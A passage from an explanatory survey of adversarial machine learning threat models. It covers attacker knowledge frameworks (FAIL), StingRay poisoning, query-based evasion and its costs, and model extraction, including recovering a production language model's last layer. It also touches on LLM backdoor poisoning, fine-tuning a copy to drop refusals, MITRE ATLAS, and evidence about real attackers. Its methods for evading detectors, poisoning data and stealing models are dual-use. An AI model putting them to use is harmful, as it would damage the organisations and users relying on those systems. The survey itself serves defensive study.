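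The results also don't show how much of the drop in the attacker's success is due to the architecture. An attacker with the target's own architecture and 70 percent of its training images succeeded only 18 percent of the time, so most of the fall from 80 percent seems to happen as soon as she loses the exact weights. None of the 11 settings tests this directly by giving her the same architecture and all the training images but making her train the network herself. If she also succeeded around 20 percent of the time in that setting, hiding the features would account for the drop from 20 percent to between 3 and 7 percent, not the whole drop from 80.

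In every leverage setting, the attacker believed that 80 percent of her attacks had worked, because the experiment let her change the whole image, as if she didn't know her limits, and then discarded her changes near the border. An attacker who knew that she could change only the centre would look for changes there, and might succeed more than 4 percent of the time. FAIL records W but not whether the attacker knows what is in it.

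JSMA may also be a poor attack for this purpose. It tries to change few pixels, whereas Demontis and colleagues found that attacks which aim for a more confident mistake transfer better. The table shows that JSMA transfers badly between these small networks. An attack that changes more pixels could produce quite different numbers.

### Poisoning with StingRay

For poisoning, Suciu and colleagues designed their own attack, StingRay, meant to make the target model misclassify one particular input that the attacker doesn't alter at test time. The attacker doesn't need to query the target. She can add samples to the training data, but someone else labels them. Each sample has to look ordinary, and the poisoned model has to work about as well as before on everything else.

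The assumption about labels is the hardest to meet for malware, because an antivirus program might label the poisoned apps as malicious. Suciu and colleagues tested this by building real Android apps and submitting them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. They excluded apps made from originals that VirusTotal already labeled malicious. Of the remaining 11,847, it labeled 89 percent as harmless, as the attacker would want.

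The experiments tested StingRay against DREBIN, with 1,717 pieces of malware as targets, and against a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, with 100 photographs as targets. The attacker could add at most 425 apps, or 0.5 percent of the training set, and at most 64 photographs. The next table gives perceived success and actual success. Actual success is the share of all her targets that the victim misclassifies when she launches only the attacks that worked on her own model. For the photographs, the shares of known features are again those she can probably see.

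| What limits the attacker | Images, perceived | Images, actual | Android, perceived | Android, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Features: knows 39% of the pixels, or 20% of the app features | 87% | 63% | 79% | 3% |
| Features: knows 66% of the pixels, or 60% of the app features | 84% | 71% | 77% | 12% |
| Algorithm: shallower network, or another training procedure | 83% | 65% | 42% | 33% |
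| Algorithm: narrower network, or other settings | 75% | 67% | 38% | 35% |
| Instances: has 70% of the images, or 10% of the apps | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |

On the images, StingRay worked about as well for weaker attackers as for the one with full knowledge. Even she overestimated her success, because the software trained the network slightly differently each time. On DREBIN, hiding features weakened the attack by far the most. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features expected 79 percent of her attacks to succeed, but only 3 percent did.

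Limited leverage also hurt the Android attacker. Her success rate fell from 50 to 32 percent when she could change only features from the manifest, about 40 percent of all features. In their slides, Suciu and colleagues use this result to argue that studies overstate the threat if they assume full leverage without saying so. Limiting her training data as well reduced her success further. With a tenth of the data, 16 percent of her attacks succeeded when she could change only manifest features, compared with 27 percent when she had full leverage.

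The image attacker did slightly better with limited leverage, succeeding in 70 to 78 percent of attacks in three settings, against 70 percent without any limit. Suciu and colleagues explain that smaller changes make the poisoned images less conspicuous and the attack more precise. The difference could also be chance, because the standard error of the difference between 70 and 78 percent is about 6 points with 100 attacks each. They also remark that success may not rise steadily with knowledge, but they base this on differences of a few points, which could be chance too.

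Some attackers also held back attacks that would have worked. When the attacker on DREBIN didn't know the target's settings and launched only the attacks she expected to work, she succeeded on 35 percent of her targets. If she had launched all her attacks, she would have succeeded on 48 percent. A defender who considers only cautious attackers may therefore underestimate what a reckless one could do.

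Two other targets inherently limited the attacker's leverage. One uses tweets and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases, and StingRay succeeded only 6 percent of the time. The other predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. There, 5 percent of attacks succeeded when the attacker had little leverage over the features, compared with 63 percent when she had more. These results are better evidence for the value of restricting leverage than the border experiment, because the restrictions weren't invented for the test.

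Existing defences did little. Suciu and colleagues tested RONI on successful attacks against DREBIN, and it corrected none of the 97 for which it finished running. A version they adapted to targeted attacks corrected 15 percent. A third defence rejected the entire training set.

### How far feature secrecy helps

Suciu and colleagues conclude that secret features are the most promising way to make a linear classifier resistant to attack. The DREBIN figures support this for the attack they tested, which doesn't adapt to gaps in the attacker's knowledge. According to their slides, they hid a random selection of features, whereas a company would choose which ones to hide. It also couldn't hide the features an app declares in its manifest.

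Keeping some features secret doesn't protect every system, and any protection ends once an attacker discovers them. Šrndić and Laskov didn't know a third of PDFRATE's features but still lowered its scores sharply. On DREBIN, by contrast, an attacker who knew 60 percent of the features succeeded in only 12 percent of her poisoning attempts. The attacks, models and measures differ too much to compare these results directly.

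All of these targets were small even in 2018. The photograph classifier was right 78 percent of the time before any attack, and DREBIN's score is a weighted sum. We can't infer from these results how hidden features or missing data would affect an attack on a large language model, which doesn't work from a list of measurements that its designers chose. Suciu and colleagues also didn't test whether larger networks with the same data would behave like the small ones.

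Leverage applies to such models more easily than the other dimensions do. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) studies an attacker who tries to change a model's decision about a written record. She may write up to ten outside comments of at most 400 characters each, but can't change the record, the question or the labels that show who wrote what. FAIL could describe the comments as writable and everything else as read-only. But her comments also mustn't contradict the record, add new facts or tell the model what to answer, and a set of writable features can't express these limits on content.

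FAIL has evidently not replaced the older vocabulary, since other recent studies describe attackers without it. *FRAUDability*, a 2023 paper on attacking systems that detect bank fraud, uses the four components from Biggio and Roli. It calls its attack gray-box because the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or parameters. *SHERLOC* uses knowledge, capability and goal, citing Barreno and colleagues.

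### What the four dimensions leave out

The algorithm dimension covers too much. The questionnaire has separate questions about the class of algorithm, the training procedure and the trained parameters, but the symbol A′ combines them. An attacker who knows only the type of model and one who has only the parameters therefore both count as having partial knowledge of the algorithm. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), which Biggio and colleagues first presented in 2013, had already listed the type of algorithm and the trained classifier as separate items.

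A′ is also the algorithm the attacker uses, which may differ from the one she knows about. Biggio and Roli's surrogate-learner case has the same problem.

*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) presents a later framework that splits knowledge into smaller pieces. It represents each source of information as an "oracle" and defines when one oracle's output dominates another's. If neither dominates, the framework combines them without ranking them, so it could list the architecture and the weights separately.

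W specifies which features the attacker can change but, unlike Φ, not how far or in which direction. It therefore can't record that Šrndić and Laskov could increase but not decrease 33 of PDFRATE's features.

FAIL does not cover control of the model, and neither does Biggio and Roli's definition of capability. FAIL also omits control over labels, although StingRay's main advantage over earlier poisoning attacks is that it doesn't need such control. Suciu and colleagues therefore have to state separately in their threat model that the attacker does not control labels.

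Queries appear only in the budget, as a maximum number. The budget doesn't record whether the target answers with a verdict or a score, although an attacker learns much more from PDFRATE's percentages than from a plain "malicious". *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* had counted such feedback as a separate kind of knowledge. When Suciu and colleagues coded the published attacks, they entered queries under instances. Their table therefore doesn't distinguish an attacker who can query the target on any input from one who has a fixed set of labeled examples.

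## Query access and what it costs the attacker

Knowledge is what an attacker knows at a given moment, and access is a channel through which she can learn more. She can have one without the other. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, mention a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware but stays encrypted in a protected part of the processor. She can query it as often as she likes without seeing its parameters. Conversely, someone who has read the toy detector's formula in a leaked document may have no way to test an app before the real attack.

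Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge class and the oracle class in Papernot and colleagues' 2015 ranking can both include attackers who query the target. Neither class specifies what the target's answers contain or how many the attacker gets. NIST's taxonomy has a separate category for query access.

### The parts of "black-box"

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, from papers going back to 2014, and sorted them by four questions about the attacker.

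| Question | Possible answers | On the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Can she query the target before the real attack? | No, or yes | She submits one app and hopes, or she tries out test apps first |
| What does each answer reveal? | The label, the scores of the top few classes, or the scores of all classes | The verdict, or the score behind it |
| How similar is her data to the target's training data? | No overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap | Programs for desktop computers, a mixture, or apps from the same store |
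| How much data does she have? | Too little to train a useful model, or enough | Fifty apps, or fifty thousand |

"Overlap" refers to the kind of data, so an attacker can have complete overlap without having any app from the maker's collection. A downloaded model complicates the last two questions. An attacker with no data can use a published model as her surrogate if it was trained on data much like the target's. Suya and colleagues classify her as having no data but the highest data quality, because she benefits from data she has never seen.

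The possible answers give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. These include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that differs at least partly from the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic case, since anyone can collect loosely similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private data. Much of the published work covers an attacker who can't query the target but has a surrogate trained on the same kind of data. A defence that has withstood many "black-box attacks" may therefore have faced only a few kinds of attacker.

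Suya and colleagues discuss rate limits, fees and the risk of arousing suspicion, but the number of queries is not one of the four questions. They cover only attacks on finished models, and warn that there is little evidence on how well findings about images apply to malware.

### What each answer reveals

In the earlier example, the attacker may add two of a hundred libraries and needs the advertising and map libraries to get past the toy detector. If the app store returns scores, she can submit the app once unchanged and once with each library. After these 101 queries, she can work out each library's weight from the change in score. If the store returns only verdicts, she may have to try all 4,950 pairs.

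*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measures this difference on a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. It defines three settings that are more restrictive than one in which a black-box attacker sees the probability of every class. In the query-limited setting, the attacker has a fixed number of queries. In the partial-information setting, she sees scores only for the top few classes, and in the label-only setting, she sees only the names of those classes, in order. For the last two settings, the experiments used the hardest version, in which the service reports a single class. The attacker had to get each picture classified as a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any pixel by more than 5 percent of its range.

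| Setting | What she sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | About $28 |
| Partial-information | The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | About $119 |
| Label-only | The top class | 90% | 2.7 million | About $6,480 |

Ilyas and colleagues put the cost of a million queries at $2,400, based on the price they report for one commercial image-checking service at the time. The dollar figures in the table apply that price to their median query counts.

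An attacker who sees only the top class gets no feedback on the class she wants until it ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from an image of that class and moved it towards the original image. In place of each score, they estimated how secure the label was by checking whether it stayed the same under 50 small random changes to the image. These extra checks probably account for most of the difference between the last two rows, since the label-only median is 54 times the partial-information median.

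The partial-information attack also worked on Google's public image-labelling service, which didn't publish its list of classes and returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues got the service to label a picture of skiers as a dog.

These counts are for attacks from 2018, and researchers have since found methods that need far fewer queries. Suya and colleagues found that access to scores still made a large difference. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack they knew of succeeded 20 percent of the time, while attacks that used all the scores almost always succeeded.

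The measurements are misleading for the intermediate setting, where a service reports only the top scores. Many commercial services do this, but the attack by Ilyas and colleagues was the only one in the collection designed for it. Suya and colleagues adapted a stronger attack to this setting and easily beat the Ilyas attack, but an attack that used only the labels mostly did better than both. An attacker can always ignore extra feedback, so the result reflects how little work had gone into using partial scores.

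Papers also compare attackers with different resources as if only their methods differed. One attack uses four surrogate models and needs 1,242 queries on average. Its inventors reported that it beat an older attack, which uses no surrogates and needs 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the older attack the same four surrogates by having it first try inputs prepared on them. It then needed an average of 117 queries and succeeded every time.

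An attacker who can't query the target also has trouble knowing when her attack is ready. Suya and colleagues prepared attacks on surrogates and checked after every step how well they would work against the target. Success on the surrogates reached 100 percent almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising for a long time. Running one attack longer raised its success rate from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent. Against a hardened target, however, success peaked after about ten steps. The attacker can't see any of this from her surrogates, but she could probably find out with a few queries to the target.

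### Queries as a source of knowledge

Suppose an attacker knows the toy detector's four features and that it computes a weighted sum, but not the weights. If the detector returns scores, she can submit an app with none of the features and then four apps with one feature each. The first score is the constant, −1.0, and each of the others differs from it by one weight. After five queries she knows all five parameters, so for the purposes of evasion she has gone from a gray-box attacker to a white-box one.

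This is model extraction, and in Biggio and Roli's notation it turns ŵ into w. With bigger models and poorer feedback, the attacker usually gets only a better ŵ. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can be enough for an attack. Its attacker sees only labels and has no large dataset. She starts with a few inputs, such as ten images of each digit, has the target label them and trains a surrogate on the answers. She then uses the surrogate to choose the next inputs to query. Each round doubles her number of labeled inputs, so 100 images would become 6,400 after six rounds.

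The attacker then prepares her attacks on the surrogate. A network hosted by MetaMind, which offered deep learning online, misclassified 84.24 percent of them, Amazon's service 96.19 percent and Google's 88.94 percent. A follow-up paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that neural networks and logistic regression could each serve as a surrogate for every type of model it studied except decision trees.

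These results are ten years old, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google model was trained on a small dataset like handwritten digits. According to Suya and colleagues, surrogates trained this way fail on complex image tasks. Newer extraction methods do better but need far more queries, at least 4 million in one example with small photographs. The attacker makes these queries only once, though, and can then use the copy for any number of attacks. If each attack would otherwise take 11,550 queries, the median in the query-limited setting, copying the model takes fewer queries in total after about 350 images. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different datasets.

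The vector θ captures almost nothing about the attacker's queries. For Papernot and colleagues' attacker, it is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) both before her first query and after her last.

Attackers have recovered some components of language models exactly and others not at all. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total. They had OpenAI's permission, and knew nothing about the parameters except what they could infer from the models' answers.

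The model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token the model might produce next. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. If it has 2,048 numbers, once the attacker has seen 2,048 sufficiently different sets of scores, every further set is a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find the list's length, called the hidden dimension, by counting the independent sets of scores. The hidden dimension is often a clue to the size of the whole model.

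| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were right. The recovered layers match the real ones almost exactly, apart from a reshuffling of the internal numbers that no set of answers could reveal. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method beyond this one layer and no immediate practical use for it. They leave open whether stealing the layer gives an attacker much more than she could already get by training a model on the target's outputs.

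The attack depended on two options that OpenAI offered to ordinary customers. One reported the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the other let the customer raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. Having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. The best method needed a quarter of a query for each token's score with the top five log-probabilities, and 3.7 queries without any log-probabilities. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. "Query access to a commercial language model" therefore described a weaker attacker after the change than before it.

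*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other components that researchers had extracted by then, including prompts and the algorithm that picks each next token. An attacker who has only some of these components fits neither w nor ŵ. Her knowledge class also changes as she works, so an evaluation that assumes a black-box attacker with a large query budget should probably consider what she will know by the time she has used all her queries.

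### The price of a flagged query

Counting queries treats them all as equal, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. An attacker on a malware detector also risks getting caught. Suppose she sees only the toy detector's verdicts and submits the original app, then the app with the advertising library, then with the map library, then with both. The detector flags the first three and passes the fourth. If the app store bans developers after three flags, she is banned before she can submit the fourth version.

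Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the target classifies as bad, c₀ is the basic price of a query and c_flagged is the extra price of a flag, such as a suspended account. What counts is the classifier's verdict, not the truth. A photograph of a puppy adds to the attacker's flags if the classifier wrongly objects to it.

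In a test of five existing label-only attacks on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 percent of the queries were flagged, depending on the attack. A query counted as flagged when the classifier returned the picture's true class. None of the attacks was designed to avoid flags, because their inventors had aimed only to keep the total number of queries low.

An attacker can often replace queries that get flagged with ones that pass. In the example with a hundred libraries, trying pairs until one passes could get her flagged 4,949 times. Suppose instead that the limit of two libraries applies only to the final app, and that the other 98 libraries don't affect the score. She can submit the app with all hundred libraries, which passes, and then take out one library at a time. The app gets flagged only when the advertising or the map library is missing, so she can identify the pair she needs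 with 101 queries and only two flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks on this principle and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack took 225 queries and raised 172 flags, while the redesigned one took 311 queries but raised only 79 flags. By the formula, the redesigned attack costs less if a flag costs more than about nine tenths as much as a basic query.

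The trade-off is less favorable for HopSkipJump, an attack that limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The original version needed a median of 1,752 queries and 953 flags. The redesigned version avoided about 340 of those flags but needed more than a million extra queries, so it helps the attacker only if avoiding one flag is worth making about 3,300 more ordinary queries.

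Companies rarely reveal enough to determine the cost of a flag, so Debenedetti and colleagues estimated it from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules as of 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed up to 1,000 photographs in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these rules, the researchers estimated that a flag costs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query, a range that includes the break-even point for HopSkipJump. If an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, the attack on the commercial detector would take about 12 accounts with the redesigned method and 25 with the original.

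Flagged queries also matter for the other kinds of access. Attacks that use scores typically start from the forbidden input and alter it step by step, so nearly all their queries raise flags until one succeeds. They need fewer queries than label-only attacks, but may not raise fewer flags. Training a surrogate on the target's answers requires some flagged examples too, and Debenedetti and colleagues didn't measure how many. An attacker who relies on transfer alone raises no flags while she prepares, but succeeds less often. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack of this kind in which a commercial service gave 18 percent of the altered images the intended wrong label.

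The formula assumes the defender judges each query separately. Some proposed defences look for suspicious sequences instead, such as a long series of nearly identical images. These defences could detect the attacker even from the hundred harmless-looking versions of the same app.

### Fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its parameters. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer can then query the result. The models that Papernot and colleagues attacked in 2016 were offered under an early, similar arrangement. Companies trained them automatically for the researchers' own accounts, and once training had finished, the researchers could reach them only through queries. Such customers know the training data they supplied, although the 2016 attack deliberately did not use it.

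Suppose the maker of the toy detector offers each customer a private copy and retrains it on the apps that customer uploads. An attacker who uploads the harmless apps from the earlier poisoning example changes w in her copy without learning any of its values, and that copy then lets her malware through.

The schemes so far describe parts of this. Biggio and Roli would call her influence causative and still write ŵ for what she knows. In Papernot and colleagues' survey, she would fall under injection, since she adds samples to the training data. But neither classification covers who uses the changed model, which decides what kind of attack it is. If the maker gives her version to other customers, she has poisoned their detector, but if only she uses it, her apps still can't get past anyone else's. With a language model, however, a private copy may be all she needs, because she could train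 it to answer requests that its provider wanted it to refuse.

Fine-tuning can also add to what an attacker knows, because she can compare the model's answers before and after training on examples she chose. A customer with only query access can't do this. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker who recovers the model's last layer could also learn how the provider's fine-tuning works by checking whether that layer has changed.

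### Access in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists access to a model as a tactic, meaning something the attacker tries to achieve during an attack. The academic schemes mostly treat access as fixed from the start. According to MITRE's *AI Model Access*, the attacker may break into the system that houses the model, use a public programming interface, or reach the model indirectly through a product or service that relies on it. She may also have access only to the physical surroundings where the system collects its data.

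In this entry, which MITRE last modified in October 2025, the level of access ranges from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the physical environment. Like Papernot and colleagues' rankings, this puts knowledge and access on a single scale, and the attacker with the printed glasses frames again belongs at both ends. The entry adds that an attacker may have different levels of access at different stages, so she could use her knowledge of the model to prepare the pattern and her physical access to wear the glasses. It doesn't distinguish between services that return labels and services that return scores.

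MITRE ATLAS also treats using query access to gain knowledge of a model as an attack in itself. *Extract AI Model* describes an attacker who collects a model's outputs and trains a copy on them, perhaps just to avoid paying for each query. Queries can reveal training data too, and *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* lists membership inference as one way to do this.

An attacker need not send her queries to the system she wants to attack. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that many applications use the same few large models, because training one is so expensive, and therefore have the same weaknesses. She can search for a weakness through her own account with the model's provider, then use it against another company's application. Any flags she raises while searching count against that account, and the company may receive only the input that works.

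## What the classifications miss about attackers in practice

The schemes described so far classify attackers that researchers imagined. They don't help a defender find out which of these attackers exist, and they mostly leave out things that matter to a criminal, such as how much an attack earns and how long it takes. Suciu and colleagues wanted the FAIL model to be realistic, but they started from what companies keep secret rather than from what criminals do.

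*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looks for evidence of actual attackers. The title refers to the many published attacks that follow the target's gradient. The first search was of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the victim of a successful evasion may never notice it, and a company that does notice has little reason to disclose the attack.

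### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a well-known company's website to steal passwords. They looked at pages from July 2022 that imitated the 40 most targeted sites. The detector could not classify 9,174 of them confidently and had passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to go through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The other pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

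The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other parts of the page on 20. On 16 pages they had left the name out. On one page they had written "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used such methods, which don't require computing gradients, for decades against software that reads text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how the phishers arrived at these changes, since only the phishers could confirm it. In their conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The choice of pages is also a problem. Biggio and Roli advise testers to seek the most confident wrong answer, and an attacker who did that successfully would get a clear "harmless" verdict, so her page would never reach the analysts.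 The study shows that simple tricks are common among the pages the detector had trouble classifying, but it can't rule out more sophisticated attacks among the pages that passed.

More recent work has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies cases from the AI Incident Database by the attacker's knowledge, among other things, but enters "N/A" for several of them.

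It may not matter much whether attackers use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever work best. A test that uses gradients can therefore find weaknesses that an attacker without them would also find, though the attacker would take longer.

### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues studied attackers' opportunities rather than their methods in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who build or run AI systems at work filled in an anonymous questionnaire, 70 of them only partly. Its questions covered, among other things, what someone outside the company could see or change.

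| What outsiders can reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| They can submit inputs and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| They can submit inputs but not see the outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model's parameters | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

White-box evasion requires the model itself and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1 percent of participants gave outsiders both, while 34.6 percent let them submit inputs. Direct access to training data was also rare, at 6.6 percent.

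However, an attacker can often reach the training data indirectly. Among participants who kept their training data closed, fewer than half said that none of it came from public sources, and a tenth took more than three quarters of it from such sources. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned models obtained from someone else. An attacker who can't alter a company's data directly may still be able to post something the company will collect, or publish a model it will download.

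Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that participants allowed with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
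| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The survey concludes that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice, where access tends to be all or nothing. That somewhat overstates the mismatch. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, so it threatens most of the 29 percent of participants who allow at least 100. The survey also gives two figures for the share of systems that outsiders can't query, 36.5 percent and 48.1 percent, apparently from the same question.

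The criticism that poisoning research assumes attackers control too much of the training data is now somewhat weaker. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 studied attacks that altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and few study participants drew that much of their data from public sources. But Souly and colleagues have since found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, regardless of what share of the training data they make up.

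Participants could only report the channels they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. Their margin of error of about 6 percent assumes a random sample, but they recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and most of the participants' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. They also didn't send the questionnaire to people who worked only with something like ChatGPT, so we can learn little from the results about companies that build products on someone else's language model. The survey counts systems rather than attacks, and the 4.1 percent open to white-box evasion could include a model that thousands of other companies use.

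### What the attack is worth

Biggio and Roli's goal component specifies which errors the attacker wants but not what she gains from them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the question from the defender's side and ask when a company should replace an ordinary model with a robust but less accurate one. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs the company cₙ and a successful attack costs it cₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

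z = p·cₐ·A / ((1 − p)·cₙ + p·cₐ)

Suppose the ordinary model is right 95 percent of the time and 1 percent of inputs are attacks. If all errors do equal harm, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05 percent. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, 86.3 percent is enough. So even for an attacker with the same knowledge and capability, how much the company should worry depends heavily on the damage she does.

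Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies, partly because training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. But their formula treats p as fixed, even though p goes up if attackers learn that an attack works and pays well. The company's loss is also a poor guide to the attacker's profit. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the two need not be equal.

Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. Raff and colleagues discuss a white-box attack that alters a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer. Anyone who could get into the hospital's systems and change the scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's written record. They make a similar argument about stealing a translation model by querying it. Researchers had copied one language pair, but a service with more than 100 languages has about 5,000 pairs, and a thief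 who wanted them all might as well build her own system. This argument is less convincing, because a thief may well want only one pair.

They also rate how realistic different attacks are for an average company, based on their own judgement. They consider evasion with partial or little knowledge realistic, and poisoning by an outsider unrealistic. The poisoning rating is hard to reconcile with the survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which many companies used public data and other people's models.

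Most of the "real-world" cases that Raff and colleagues re-examined come from MITRE ATLAS. They excluded cases in which people fooled a system by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. Excluding these cases makes sense in a study of automated attacks, but it leaves out the most typical ones if Apruzzese and colleagues are right about how real attackers work.

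### Time, skill and computing power

Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, and the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues adds a term for flagged queries. Neither measure includes the attacker's working time. Apruzzese and colleagues show how much this time matters with data from a 2021 contest. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get them past seven detectors that returned probabilities. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked those teams by fewest queries.

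| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | Team and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 | Two researchers from Kaspersky, a security company, who altered the pages by hand |
| Second | 343 | 41 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | 12 | One person, who relied on expertise |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The fourth team's attack used by far the most queries, but a program did most of the work, so it may have been the easiest option for a criminal with no limit on queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also estimate that the winners needed eight times as much working time as the person in third place, which is doubtful. Two people working for 42 days would put in seven times as much time as one person working for 12 days, and the winners submitted nothing before day 31, so their actual working time is unknown. The winners also followed the leaderboard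 and knew how low a query count they had to beat.

Security companies see the attacker's effort in much the same way. In a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an altered input takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different working attacks with no common feature that a defender could use to recognise them. Computing power seems to matter less, at least in some cases. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, trying more candidate changes at each step made the attack more successful, but the gains soon levelled off.

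Published research mostly ignores these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 27 percent didn't mention economics. According to their slides, only three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### The system around the model

The same review found that only a fifth of the papers ran experiments on real systems. In a real system, the model may be the last thing an attacker has to deal with. One of the authors works at Meta, and the paper describes how Facebook stops spam in four layers:

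1. The first layer blocks automated traffic, which includes most attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The third looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, for example by acting too fast.
4. The fourth examines the content, for instance with a neural network that recognises nudity.

Research papers usually attack only the fourth layer, the neural network. A spammer who has that network's exact parameters counts as a white-box attacker, but the parameters don't help her if the first layer stops her script. She usually can't tell which layer caught her. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, ask her to prove she is human or do nothing for the time being, and its response to the same post may differ from day to day. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users can't tell whether, when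 or why it acted. "Query access" describes such a system badly, because the attacker can send inputs but gets no dependable answer.

Attackers can also exploit other parts of the system. Xiao and colleagues made an image that became a different picture when software shrank it for the model. The model labeled the shrunken picture correctly, so by the usual definition it made no mistake, but the attack worked. Nassi and colleagues projected flat human figures in front of self-driving cars, and the cars stopped, as they were designed to do for a person.

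A complicated system doesn't guarantee safety either. In a 2020 contest, the winning malware detector combined machine learning with known malware signatures and a defence against repeated queries. It stopped 77 percent of the malware contestants submitted. The winner of the attacking round got all 50 of his team's samples past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware in another program.

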